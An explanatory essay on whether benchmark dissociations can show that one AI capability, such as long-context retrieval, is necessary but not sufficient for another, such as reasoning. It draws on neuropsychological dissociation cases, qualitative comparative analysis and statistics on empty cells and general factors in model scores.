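# Necessary but Not Sufficient: Inferring Prerequisite Capabilities from Benchmark Dissociations

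## What it means for one capability to require another

Researchers test AI systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Besides reporting scores, they often want to claim that one of a system's abilities depends on another. For example, a common claim about language models, the systems behind chatbots, is that a model cannot reason over a long document unless it can find facts in it. People who make this claim usually add that finding the facts is not enough, so they call retrieval (finding a given piece of information in the text) "necessary but not sufficient" for reasoning.

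*A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that suits this claim well. The test fills texts of up to 128,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) with biographies of invented people. The simpler questions ask for facts, such as one person's hobby. The reasoning questions extend these, for example by asking for the difference in age between two people or by requiring a model to follow a trail through several biographies that depend on one another. Among 18 models, GPT-4o and two versions of Qwen2.5 scored over 85% on the simpler questions, while the best score on reasoning was 66.5%.

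Newer models show the same pattern. *SCOUT* (2026), a paper on long-text understanding, describes leading models as near-perfect at simple retrieval but still prone to failure when an answer combines information from across a document. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, Jain and Velingker (2026) had GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 search long lists for runs of words that meet some condition. The models did well on several of the simplest searches, and accuracy generally fell as the searches became more demanding. Whether gaps like these are evidence that reasoning requires retrieval depends on exactly what that claim means.

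### Stating the claim

The claim that one capability (the target, Y) requires another (the prerequisite, X) means that no system in a class S can have Y without X. In the example, Y is reasoning over a long document, X is finding facts in it, and S might be all language models that receive the document as part of their input.

X and Y are capabilities, meaning things a system can reliably do across a stated range of conditions, whereas a benchmark score is the result of one test under its own conditions. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) offers the notation f|_A ≈ g, meaning that on the set of inputs A, the model f behaves approximately like g, the task done correctly. A must be specified because a model may find facts in 8,000 tokens of text and miss them in 128,000. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*,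 Harding and Sharadin propose that a model has a capability, roughly, when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried", and they mainly aim to make that idea precise for machine learning.

A benchmark's name is a poor guide to what the benchmark measures. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) points out that a broad knowledge benchmark may mix simple recall with multi-step reasoning, and that questions from two different benchmarks may call for the same operations. Evaluators also cannot observe a capability directly. *ECBD* (2024), a framework for designing benchmarks, treats it as something they infer from evidence, and they may credit a model with a capability it lacks or miss one it has. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the second error in a false-belief test, which checks whether a system can track what someone wrongly believes.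 A model may fail because it cannot answer in the required format, even though the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers show the relevant competence.

### Two claims in one phrase

Swartz (1997), in *The Concepts of Necessary Conditions and Sufficient Conditions*, gives the standard definitions. A condition is necessary for another if its absence guarantees the absence of the other, and sufficient if its presence guarantees the presence of the other. A lottery ticket is necessary for winning the lottery and, sadly, not sufficient. For capabilities, X is necessary for Y within a class S if no system in S can have Y without X. X is sufficient for Y within S if every system in S that has X also has Y. "Necessary but not sufficient" therefore joins two statements:

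- No system in S can have Y without X.
- Some system in S has X and lacks Y.

One well-tested model that has capability X but lacks capability Y is enough to show that X is not sufficient for Y. The claim that X is necessary for Y covers every system in the class, including those nobody has built yet. Models that retrieve well but reason badly, for example, do not show that reasoning requires retrieval, because they could exist even if another model reasoned well without retrieving.

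*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) provides good evidence that retrieval is not sufficient for solving a problem. Du and colleagues took short problems and inserted irrelevant text between the information and the question. In a separate run, they had the model recite the information and the question word for word. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct recited both perfectly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems stretched to 30,000 tokens, yet its accuracy at solving the problems fell by 24.2%. Because they tested retrieval on the same problems, they could largely rule out the possibility that the model had passed a different retrieval test but missed the facts it needed here. But they designed the experiment to keep retrieval close to perfect, so it provides no evidence on whether retrieval is necessary.

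Evaluators call it a dissociation when a system passes one test and fails another. Neuropsychologists use the same term for patients who have lost one ability and kept another. In a one-way dissociation, some systems pass the test of X and fail the test of Y, and none does the reverse. In a double dissociation, some systems pass only the test of X and others pass only the test of Y. A violating case is a system that passes the test of the target capability but fails the test of its presumed prerequisite.

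The word "can" in the definition of "necessary" matters. If "no system can have Y without X" meant only that no system happens to, then, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* explains, any truth would be a necessary condition of everything, and the sun's being made of gas would be necessary for elephants to have four legs. Similarly, every current model that can solve olympiad geometry problems can probably also write a limerick, but nobody concludes that geometry requires limericks. To claim that Y requires X is to claim that something prevents a system from having Y without X, which implies predictions about models that nobody has tested.

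The same entry distinguishes a reason for thinking that something is so from a reason why it is so. If someone opened a locked door without force, we have a reason for thinking they used the key, and their using the key is a reason why they could open it. Likewise, a model's success on a long document may be a reason for thinking that it can retrieve, but showing that it succeeded because of retrieval takes further argument.

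Four things might prevent a system from having one capability without the other: the meaning of the words, the demands of the task, the system's architecture, and the way the system learns.

### Requirements by definition

A square requires four sides because having four sides is part of what "square" means, so we don't need to examine squares to confirm it. Some claims about AI capabilities are also true by definition, and Bhatt (2025) is unusually open about this. *Bhatt Conjectures* proposes "necessary-but-not-sufficient" benchmarks for reasoning and understanding and calls them tautologies, true by construction.

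Bhatt defines a system as reasoning about a class of problems if and only if it solves them correctly from any logically equivalent statement and keeps succeeding when their surface form lies outside its training data. One suggested test is to rewrite the constraints of a Sudoku in formal logic and see whether the system still solves it. Understanding a domain means turning any faithful representation of a statement into an internal state from which the system can recover whether the statement is true. This must also work on material unlike the training data and for new questions, such as what follows from the statement. Deep understanding further requires a correct causal model of the domain, awareness of one's own reliability, and subjective experience. Bhatt calls subjective experience untestable, so no benchmark could certify deep understanding.

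Under these definitions, coping with a change of notation is necessary for reasoning, and no experiment could show otherwise. Suppose a model solves every Sudoku in the usual grid but fails when the same puzzles are written in formal logic. This would not count as reasoning without the prerequisite, because under Bhatt's definition the model is not reasoning about that class of problems.

The paper's conclusion calls the criteria "necessary but not sufficient" for reasoning and understanding, but "if and only if" makes them sufficient as well. The most sensible reading is probably that they suffice for reasoning as Bhatt defines it but not for some fuller, human-like kind. But then the claim that they are necessary must also be about the fuller kind, and a stipulated definition cannot establish that. It would need an argument, which would be hard to make because people often solve a puzzle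 in one wording and fail it in another.

Bhatt also holds that understanding implies reasoning and not the reverse, because reasoning correctly about a statement requires first mapping its meaning. But that makes the mapping a prerequisite of reasoning, whereas the claim makes reasoning a prerequisite of understanding. If understanding does imply reasoning, it is because the definition of understanding already includes working out what follows from a statement.

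A definition of this kind is still useful because it fixes what evaluators should test. Whether a particular model meets it is, as Bhatt says, a real question, and so is whether any actual model meets one of the two conditions for reasoning without the other. But the definition cannot predict which abilities will occur together. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, warn against forgetting this. If a human competence is defined partly by its physical implementation, language models are excluded by definition rather than by experimental evidence.

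### Requirements from the task

In *Beyond Context Length*, Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026) draw the steps to an answer as a graph. One of their examples is the question "Which film came out first, *Bichunmoo* or *Musa*?" The two release years are separate lookups, and the comparison depends on both. Any person or language model that answers by comparing the years must therefore have both.

This holds only if the answer has to come from the document. A model that learned the release dates in training could answer without reading anything, which is why Qin and colleagues removed questions that a screening model got right without the text. Swartz describes an everyday version of the problem. A textbook lists good batteries among the necessary conditions for hearing music from a Walkman, a portable cassette player. But a plug-in adapter also works, so the Walkman only needs a power source.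 A presumed prerequisite may likewise be one of several ways to supply what a task needs.

Researchers can also easily define a prerequisite too broadly. Yang and colleagues expected that no model would score higher on calculating age differences than on retrieving two facts, because the calculation includes retrieving two facts. Some models, including InternLM3 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, did score higher. The retrieval test covered every type of attribute, while calculating an age difference requires retrieving only birth dates, and these models were better at finding dates than textual facts.

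Which of two capabilities requires the other can depend on the task. *RecaLLM* (2026), a paper on retrieval during reasoning, includes a test in which the model must solve a maths problem to learn which entry to look up, so in that test retrieval requires reasoning. Anyone who claims that reasoning requires retrieval should therefore specify the tasks for which this holds.

### Requirements from the architecture

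Other requirements come from how a kind of system is built. Most language models are transformers, a neural network design that in its standard form does a fixed number of computation steps before producing each token. Millière and Rathkopf cite theoretical work showing that a transformer that answers directly cannot solve many problems that need a long sequence of steps. Writing out intermediate steps lets it do more computation. Solving such problems therefore requires standard transformers to produce and use intermediate text.

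A model with a different design may not have the same requirement. Millière and Rathkopf also describe an experimental model that repeatedly refines its internal state before it produces a word. Its scores on reasoning benchmarks rose with the number of rounds of refinement, even though it wrote out no steps.

A claim that one capability requires another has to specify which class of systems it covers. Swartz's example is that a microscope is necessary *for human beings* to see viruses, and that qualifier is easy to drop when the subject is thinking. If people add long numbers by carrying digits and a network has learned some other general method, carrying is at most a requirement for people. Millière and Rathkopf call it "mechanistic chauvinism" to assume that a method unlike the human one cannot be real competence. They accept that researchers will start with human abilities as a template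 for what to look for, but reject treating those abilities as necessary conditions.

The definition of the class should also specify which tools the systems can use. A language model that counts badly on its own may count well with a Python interpreter, so a requirement that holds for models without tools may not hold for models with them. The class must also contain at least one system that has the target capability, because otherwise the claim that no system has the target without the prerequisite is trivially true.

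### Requirements for learning

A system may need different things to learn a task than to perform it. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) examines models that fail to learn multi-digit multiplication from standard fine-tuning (further training on examples). They settle on a solution that lacks the necessary links between distant digits. A model does learn it through implicit chain-of-thought, a method that begins with written steps and gradually removes them. The finished model multiplies without writing the steps, so they helped it learn but are not required for performance. They are not strictly required for learning either, because training also succeeds without them when researchers add a second objective, predicting a running sum. What learning requires therefore depends on the training method as well as the class of systems.

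*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) hypothesizes that during pretraining, tasks emerge no later than the tasks researchers built to depend on them, and that the order is similar across models. Testing this takes scores from many points in training, because a finished model's scores don't show which ability came first. Yang and colleagues have a small amount of such data, from the stage of training that extended Qwen2.5-7B to longer texts. In that run, retrieval improved but accuracy on reasoning stayed around 10% (leaving aside age differences, which behaved like retrieval, and rankings of two people, where guessing already gives 50%).

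### Where benchmark data can help

When a requirement holds by definition, benchmark data can show which systems meet the definition but cannot confirm or refute the requirement. When a requirement comes from the task, the argument rests mainly on analysing the task, and scores help check whether the analysis missed another route to the answer or described the prerequisite too broadly. Scores matter most for requirements that come from the architecture, because outside the few cases that a theorem covers, nobody can derive these from a definition or a task. One reliable counterexample refutes such a requirement for the class, and finding none among many varied models gives it some support. Testing requirements for learning takes scores from successive stages of training, preferably from runs in which researchers deliberately vary what the model learns first.

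## What passes and failures show about a requirement

Suppose evaluators give a group of models a test of finding facts in a document (X) and a test of reasoning over it (Y), and score each as a pass or a fail. Each model lands in one of four cells:

| | Passes the test of Y | Fails the test of Y |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the test of X | Settles neither claim alone | Refutes the claim that X is sufficient |
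| Fails the test of X | Violating case: counts against the claim that X is necessary | Settles neither claim alone |

Concluding that X is not necessary for Y usually requires more caution than concluding that X is not sufficient. Models that pass X but fail Y tend to be common, so a few wrong results would not change the conclusion that X is insufficient. Because models that fail X but pass Y tend to be rare, a few wrong results may account for all of them.

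The other two cells, where models pass both tests or fail both, are not enough on their own to settle either claim. Large models pass most tests and very small models fail most of them, so almost any pair of tests will fill both cells, even unrelated ones such as geometry and limericks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models and confirmed that they have a "general factor" of capability: models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others.

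The correlation between the two scores is a poor test of a requirement because it mixes all four cells. If 20 of 60 models pass both tests, 35 pass only X, 5 fail both and none passes only Y, the requirement holds without exception, but the correlation between passing X and passing Y is only about 0.2. If instead 27 pass both, 27 fail both, 3 pass only X and 3 pass only Y, the correlation is 0.8, even though three models appear to violate the requirement.

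Political scientists have the same problem when they study what an outcome such as democracy requires. In a review of *Necessary Conditions*, a 2003 collection edited by Gary Goertz and Harvey Starr, Carsten Schneider thinks the book's most forceful point is that the usual measures of association give flawed results for claims about necessary conditions. Several of its contributors recommend choosing cases by their outcome. For AI models, this would mean collecting the ones that pass Y and checking whether any fail X.

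### One-way and double dissociations

If X is necessary but not sufficient for Y, the results should show a one-way dissociation, in which some systems pass only X but none pass only Y. A double dissociation, in which some systems pass only X and others pass only Y, suggests that neither requires the other, because each group passes one without the other.

Neuropsychologists value double dissociations for a different reason, as evidence that two abilities depend on separate systems. Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, traces the idea to a 1955 paper by the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber. Damage to the temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, impairs the ability to tell things apart by sight. If the same damage spares the sense of touch, sight may simply be more vulnerable, which Teuber called "hierarchy of function rather than separate localization". A second patient with damage elsewhere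 and the reverse pattern would be better evidence of separate systems.

By contrast, evaluators who claim a requirement hope to find a hierarchy, so the second patient would count against their claim. But a one-way dissociation is fairly weak evidence for a requirement, partly because it also appears when one test is simply harder than the other.

### Testing a requirement on memory patients

A classic test of a requirement concerned human memory. In the dominant model of the 1960s, information reached long-term memory through short-term memory, so long-term memory required everything that short-term memory required and more. Davies describes how a patient known as HM fitted this model. After surgeons removed tissue from the inner side of both temporal lobes, HM could no longer form lasting memories of new events. His short-term memory was intact, and he could repeat six digits forwards and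 five backwards. According to the model, the surgery had removed something that long-term memory requires but short-term memory does not.

But HM's case was a weak test of the model. He had the presumed prerequisite and lacked the target, which a model with two separate routes into memory could explain just as easily. A stronger test was the prediction that anyone with impaired short-term memory would also have impaired long-term memory.

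In 1969 and 1970, Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice described KF, a patient with damage to the left parietal area of his brain from a severe head injury. When he heard two digits, he could recall only the first, and he also did poorly with letters and words. Yet he scored normally on a test of learning pairs of items, which requires storing new material in long-term memory. Shallice later recalled telling Warrington, when he first heard about KF, that this was "theoretically impossible". The case shifted support towards models in which information can enter long-term memory without passing through the short-term store for spoken material.

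A patient called GR provided similar evidence against a theory of reading. The dominant model held that readers must convert print into sound before they can reach a word's meaning. After a missile injury to the brain, GR read "daughter" aloud as "sister" and "guilty" as "hangman". "Hangman" shares no speech sounds with "guilty", so GR had evidently not sounded the word out, but the two are related in meaning, so he had understood something of what it meant. John Marshall, who studied GR with Freda Newcombe, had at first told her that such errors were impossible. GR is a weaker counterexample than KF because his grasp of meaning may itself have been impaired. His errors show that people can get some meaning from print without converting it into sound, but not that they can read normally that way.

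KF was not the only patient of his kind, although critics have suggested that such patients are too rare, or too unusual in how their brains handle language, to support general conclusions. *Developing the Concept of Working Memory*, a first-person history of the field, describes a small group of patients with digit spans of around two items who could still transfer new information into long-term memory. *A double dissociation between memory span and word processing among neurological patients* (Bormann, Seyboth and colleagues, 2025) added nine more. On average, the nine repeated 24 of 60 lists of digits correctly, compared with 55 for healthy people. Eight also took a test of memory over a longer delay, and seven of those recognised the material normally.

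Researchers still disagree about what these patients have lost. *Verbal Working Memory as Emergent from Language Comprehension and Production* notes that KF's poor repetition and spared word knowledge would typically count as conduction aphasia, a language disorder, although KF also did badly when he did not have to speak. Majerus, Cowan and Oberauer, who regard short-term memory as an activated part of long-term memory, dispute that the new patients are evidence of two independent systems. Logie (2026), in *The status and interpretation of neuropsychological evidence*, suspects that some of this disagreement comes from relabelling the same deficit, since repeating a list of words is both a memory task and a language task.

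Bormann (2026), in *Both dissociations need to be considered*, replies that the critics neglect the opposite case, a patient called HS. She could name only 10 of 20 pictures but repeated 39 of 60 lists of digits, more than any of the nine. How HS is classified depends on the pass mark. Her 39 was still well below the healthy average, so if a pass means performing in the normal range, she fails both tests, which doesn't show whether either ability requires the other. She contributes to a double dissociation only when researchers compare her with the other patients.

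The evidence counts against the model of the 1960s whether the patients' deficit is one of memory or of language, because most of them formed new long-term memories despite a badly impaired store for spoken material. A defender of the model could reply that the store was only reduced, and that a little of it may be enough. Narrower requirements may also hold. Seven of the nine patients took a test of tapping blocks in order, and all did better on it than with digits, so long-term memory might still require a short-term store of some kind. Bormann and colleagues also report that virtually everyone with this deficit has trouble learning new word forms. Perhaps people need verbal short-term memory to learn an unfamiliar word, but not to remember that two familiar words go together.

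### Subtractivity and universality

Neuropsychologists rely on two assumptions to draw conclusions about human memory from a few injured people. Subtractivity is the assumption that brain damage can remove parts of the mental system but cannot add new ones. This rules out the possibility that KF's brain built a new route into long-term memory after the injury. Universality is the assumption that all healthy people have the same basic arrangement of parts, which rules out the possibility that KF had an unusual route all along.

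Subtractivity allows for workarounds, in which a patient uses surviving parts in a new way. If KF learned his pairs through a workaround, his case would reveal little about how healthy people learn them. But it would still show that a human brain can learn them with very little verbal short-term memory, which is enough to support a claim about what is possible.

Even among people, a requirement may not be universal. David Plaut and colleagues, who simulate reading with neural networks, propose that healthy readers differ in how much they rely on meaning to pronounce irregular words such as "pint". Losing access to meaning would then ruin some people's reading of these words but not others'. Max Coltheart, who favours a rival model, calls this explanation circular and unfalsifiable. Davies notes that there may be no independent evidence of how a patient read before the injury.

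Neither assumption carries over neatly to AI models. Most benchmark comparisons involve no damage. A model that fails a retrieval test is usually a different model with different training, and it never had the ability in the first place. Subtractivity becomes relevant when researchers disable parts of a trained network. Without further training, the network cannot develop new parts, so the assumption holds better for it than for a brain.

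However, networks often have spare capacity. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes models as highly redundant overall, yet prone to losing one specific function when researchers disrupt a critical circuit. *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (2026) considers a model that loses nearly half its layers without doing worse on a benchmark of language understanding. It concludes that either the removed layers contributed nothing to language understanding or the benchmark does not measure it. A third possibility is that the remaining layers could do the same job. So a model that keeps Y after researchers disable a component involved in X is not necessarily a violating case, because it may still have X.

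Universality fits AI models even less well, since they differ in architecture, size and training. They may still share some structure with each other and with people. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that language models, like people, show modularity, the division of a system into somewhat independent parts, and suggests that it may be a general principle of intelligent systems. But Haznitrama and colleagues found that people and models fail at different parts of the same tasks, which is another reason not to assume that human prerequisites apply to models.

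Unlike with patients, researchers sometimes know what a model lacks without testing for it. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) proposes using such gaps to study how cognition is organised, and suggests comparing text-only models with speech-trained ones to study routes to reading. This is close to the question that GR raised. A text-only model is not trained on speech, so if it understands print, some system can get from print to meaning without exposure to speech, though this doesn't show that people can. A text-only model may also have learned a good deal about how words sound from spelling and rhyme, so a missing component doesn't guarantee a missing capability.

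### What follows logically and what does not

Davies's main argument is that a double dissociation has no special logical force. Separate systems cannot be deduced from one, as neuropsychologists are commonly thought to do, and a counterexample from Plunkett and Bandelow (2006) shows this. They trained a single network to form English plurals and past tenses, then made 13,720 damaged copies, each missing a random 1% of the connections. In 126 copies, accuracy on regular verbs stayed at 95% or more of its original level while accuracy on irregular verbs fell to 50% or less. In one copy the reverse happened. The network therefore showed a double dissociation without having separate systems for the two kinds of verb.

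Davies replies that neuropsychologists infer separate systems because they are the best explanation of the evidence, as scientists do elsewhere. Bayes' theorem describes how the evidence (DD, a double dissociation) changes the odds between a theory with two systems (T2) and a theory with one (T1):

P(T2 | DD) / P(T1 | DD) = [P(DD | T2) / P(DD | T1)] × [P(T2) / P(T1)]

In Davies's made-up example, two patients have a 0.001 probability of showing a double dissociation if one system handles both tasks. If there are two systems, the probability is 0.0255, because the systems may be in different places, where an injury can damage one and spare the other. Finding a double dissociation therefore multiplies the odds in favour of two systems by 25.5. But someone who started with odds of 100 to 1 against two systems would still favour a single system by about 4 to 1.

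This argument is about the step from a double dissociation to separate systems. The step from a violating case to the failure of a requirement, however, is a deduction. If a system in the class has Y and lacks X, then Y does not require X in that class, however many subsystems the system contains. For example, one damaged copy of Plunkett and Bandelow's network handled irregular verbs well and regular verbs badly, so networks of that kind can do the first without doing the second well, even though a single system handles both. Evaluators still have to infer that the system actually has Y and lacks X. This again requires finding the best explanation, because an apparent violating case may be a real exception or a faulty test result.

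A violating case among mature systems also doesn't show what they needed in order to learn. KF presumably had a working short-term memory until his injury, and it may have helped his long-term memory develop. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025) argues that abilities can be dissociable and still affect each other, as when language shapes how people process what they see. Davies notes that two pathways may depend on each other during learning and later operate independently.

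Plunkett and Bandelow's experiment also shows how easily researchers can miss a violating case. Suppose they had damaged only 1,000 copies. On average, about nine would have kept only regular verbs, and there would have been a 93% chance of finding none that kept only irregular verbs. Finding none would have looked like a one-way dissociation, and someone might have concluded that handling irregular verbs requires handling regular ones.

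### How much an empty cell shows

Suppose evaluators test 60 models. Of these, 20 pass the test of Y, and all 20 also pass the test of X, so the cell for violating cases is empty. If a share p of all models that pass Y would fail X, the chance of seeing no violating case among 20 independent models is (1 − p)^20, which falls to 5% when p is about 14%. So the evaluators can say with 95% confidence only that violating cases make up less than about 14% of the models that pass Y.

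For n models, the upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n for samples larger than 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend the 3/n rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who have not yet had a particular complication, and warn that its absence from a series of operations does not mean it will never happen. About 300 independent models would bring the bound down to 1%, but no number would bring it to zero, which is what a requirement implies. The bound also applies only to models like those in the sample, not to the whole class.

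The 20 models are probably not independent either, because developers often build new models from old ones and train them on overlapping data. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) links models' shared failures to the apparent similarity of the processes that generate their outputs. *LLM DNA* (2025) reconstructs models' family tree from their behaviour. It generally recovers the real history without using release dates, including the step from Llama 2 to Llama 3. If the 20 models come from five families and each family counts once, the upper bound rises from 14% to about 45%.

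Counting each family once may be too strict, because related models can differ. Linguists face the same problem with related languages, which may share a feature because they inherited it. *Computational Typology* (2025) uses a statistical model in which each language has one component shared with its family and one of its own. In a study of how two grammatical features correlate, this statistical model fitted the data far better than one that treated the languages as independent. A similar analysis of AI models would normally give a bound between 14% and 45%.

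Hug (2013), in *Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, cites two minimum numbers of supporting cases for a claim of necessity, six from Douglas Dion and seven from Bear Braumoeller and Gary Goertz. Twenty independent models would meet both minimums, but five model families would be too few for either.

Evaluators can also take into account what they believed before the test. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends this when an event is possible but has not yet occurred, and advises researchers to be "candid" rather than "conservative". Suppose that if X is not required for Y, 10% of models that pass Y would fail X. The chance that 20 independent models that pass Y would all pass X is then 12%, so observing this multiplies the odds in favour of the requirement by about 8. With five independent families, the chance is 59%, and the same observation multiplies the odds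 by only 1.7. Either result might reasonably convince someone who already has a strong argument from the nature of the task, but most of their confidence would come from that argument.

The 14% upper bound for models that pass Y leaves out the 40 models that fail it. Seawright (2002), in *Testing for Necessary and/or Sufficient Causation*, argues against ignoring such cases and holds that every case in a carefully defined population is useful. One reason to agree is that, before the tests, any of the 60 models could have turned out to be a violating case. Counting all 60 gives a 95% upper bound of about 5% on the share of violating cases. But only a third of the models pass Y, so 5% of all models would be about 15% of those that pass, and on this measure the other 40 models add almost nothing.

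They are more useful for checking whether the cell could easily be empty by chance. Suppose 57 of the 60 models pass X and three fail it. If X and Y were unrelated, the chance that all three would be among the 40 models that fail Y is (40 × 39 × 38) / (60 × 59 × 58), or 29%, so the empty cell would be very weak evidence that Y requires X. If seven models failed X, the chance would be just under 5%, and if 30 did, it would be less than one in 100 million. *Data analysis*, a chapter on a statistical method for studying necessary conditions, likewise warns that an empty corner may be random when most cases have X without Y.

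Even a tiny probability here rules out only the possibility that X and Y are unrelated, which was already unlikely because models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. A general difference in ability between models could also leave the cell empty, even if neither capability requires the other.

### When a true requirement seems to have exceptions

Testing errors can also put models in the cell when it should be empty. Suppose Y does require X, and 20 models that pass the test of Y have both capabilities. Suppose also that the test of X has a slip rate of 5%, so a model with the capability fails it one time in 20. If the slips are independent, the chance that all 20 models pass the test of X is 0.95^20, or about 36%, which leaves a 64% chance that at least one model appears to violate a true requirement. A model with neither capability could add another apparent violation by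 passing the test of Y by luck.

Evaluators who reject a requirement after one violating case will therefore often reject true requirements. Braumoeller and Goertz suggest testing whether there are more exceptions than measurement error would explain. Hug applies their test to the claim that a strong welfare state requires a strong left-wing party. Of ten countries without such a party, only Ireland had a strong welfare state. The lower 95% bound on the rate of exceptions is 0.5%, well below the error rate of about 6% that Hug assumes, so Ireland may be a measurement error and the test does not reject the claim. But with so few cases, Hug estimates that the test would fail to reject a false claim almost 60% of the time.

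With 20 models and a slip rate of 5%, the same reasoning allows up to three violating cases, because slips alone would produce three or more about 8% of the time but four or more less than 2% of the time. This only works if evaluators have a good estimate of the slip rate, because anyone who assumes a high enough rate can explain away any number of violating cases.

Retesting the apparent violating cases with new questions is usually better. If slips are independent, a model that has X has a 1 in 400 chance of failing both tests, and the chance that any of the 20 models does so is about 5%. But some slips are not independent. A model that cannot produce answers in the required format will fail every retest that uses that format, so evaluators also need to test X in a different one.

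## When a harder test looks like a dependent one

A one-way dissociation can arise simply because one test is harder than the other, even if neither capability requires the other. Suppose 60 models differ in a single general ability, spread evenly over a scale from 0 to 100. A model passes the test of X if its ability is above 30 and the test of Y if its ability is above 70, and X and Y are otherwise unrelated. Eighteen models then pass both tests, 24 pass only X, 18 pass neither, and none passes only Y, just as none would if Y required X.

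This is a difficulty artefact, and the calculations that rule out chance do not rule it out. They show only that the two tests are related, which is true here because both measure the same ability. Testing more models doesn't help decide between the two explanations, because both predict that the cell would still be empty with 6,000 models.

Psychometricians, who study how to measure mental abilities, call an ordering like this a Guttman scale. On a perfect Guttman scale, anyone who passes a test also passes every easier one. *Guttman Coefficients and Rasch Data* quotes an example from arithmetic, in which a correct answer on subtraction predicts a correct answer on addition but not necessarily on multiplication. The scale doesn't explain the order. Subtraction may require addition, or schools may teach addition first and give children more practice at it. A child who had learned only subtraction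 would show that it doesn't require addition, but few schoolchildren learn subtraction alone.

### A general factor in model scores

The single ability in the example is invented, but real model scores are fairly close to what one ability would produce. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs, so most of them put models in a similar order. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type, such as two maths tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks of different types.

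Haznitrama and colleagues used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities that could explain the correlations among many tests. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variance in ten benchmarks. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) found a similar pattern on a July 2026 leaderboard. Among 96 model configurations (each one model at one reasoning setting) with scores on all 12 benchmarks, every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, and a single component captured 79% of the variance.

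Some of this reflects the models' release dates and sizes. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that early models are bad at everything and late models are good at everything, which inflates the correlations in any sample that spans several years. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the main factor is largely a proxy for model size. According to Zhu, removing the effect of size lowered the average correlation in Kearns's data from 0.64 to 0.48. In Zhu's own data, adjusting for release date cut the main factor's share of the benchmarks' common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the sample was small enough that the true drop could be zero.

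A difficulty artefact can arise in much the same way whether the shared cause is ability, size or date. If later and larger models do better on tests of every kind, they will pass the easy tests before the hard ones, and the cell for models that pass the harder test but fail the easier one will tend to stay empty.

But the general factor does not cover every kind of test. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and found that one factor explained only 47% of the variance. Three factors fitted much better, and two of them, truthfulness and strictness in refusing requests, were almost uncorrelated. General ability would therefore be a poor rival explanation if someone claimed that one of these required the other. The general factor may also be weakening. In Krakauer's data, its share of the variance on four benchmarks fell from 92% among models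 released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. But these figures come from only eight and four models, respectively.

A general factor also doesn't mean that models have a single underlying ability. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* contrasts two possible worlds that would produce nearly the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so developers who improve it improve everything. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on all of them.

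Epoch AI sees slight evidence for the contingent world in a second, weaker pattern. Some models do better than their overall level would suggest at tasks such as operating a computer, and worse at vision and perhaps maths. Epoch AI calls this pattern "Claudiness" because the five models that fit it best were all versions of Claude. In a contingent world, a one-way dissociation may arise because nobody has had a commercial reason to build a model with Y and without X, even though such a model might be quite feasible.

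### What one damaged system can do

Neuropsychologists had the same problem long before language models. Davies quotes Tim Shallice's example of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. Rare words are harder to read, so the difference doesn't show that the brain has a separate system for them. Shallice calls this kind of difference a resource artefact. Damage reduces some resource that both tasks use, and performance on the more demanding task declines first.

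Bullinaria and Chater (1993), in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a small network to copy strings of eight binary digits, except that for 32 of the 256 possible strings it had to flip the last three digits. When they rescaled all its connections together, the network got 97% of the exceptions wrong and none of the regular strings. It had no separate part for the exceptions, which were just easier to disrupt. Removing one particular connection instead caused errors on 41.5% of the regular strings and none of the exceptions. They attribute such reversals to the network's small size, which lets a single connection matter a great deal.

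Shallice analysed these cases with performance/resource curves, which plot the score on a task against the amount of resource that remains. The curves can have any shape as long as having more of the resource never makes performance worse. Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues (2003), in *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research*, describe two patients who differ only in how much they have lost. One has 75% of the resource left and the other has 30%. On task A, the score falls in proportion to the loss. On task C, losing up to 30% has almost no effect, but performance then drops steeply. With made-up scores for task C, the results might be:

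| | Task A | Task C |
|---|---|---|
| Patient with 75% of the resource | 75 | 100 |
| Patient with 30% of the resource | 30 | 10 |

The first patient does better on C than on A, and the second does better on A than on C. A single damaged system explains this pattern, even though it resembles a double dissociation. The columns show that, unlike in a double dissociation, the first patient scores higher than the second on both tasks.

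If both tasks depend on one resource, they cannot rank two patients in opposite orders. Suppose patient P scores higher than patient Q on task A. Since more of the resource never lowers a score, P must have more of it, so P must do at least as well as Q on task C. If Q reliably does better on C, no single resource can explain the results. To rule out a resource artefact, researchers therefore need a crossing between patients, in which each beats the other on one task.

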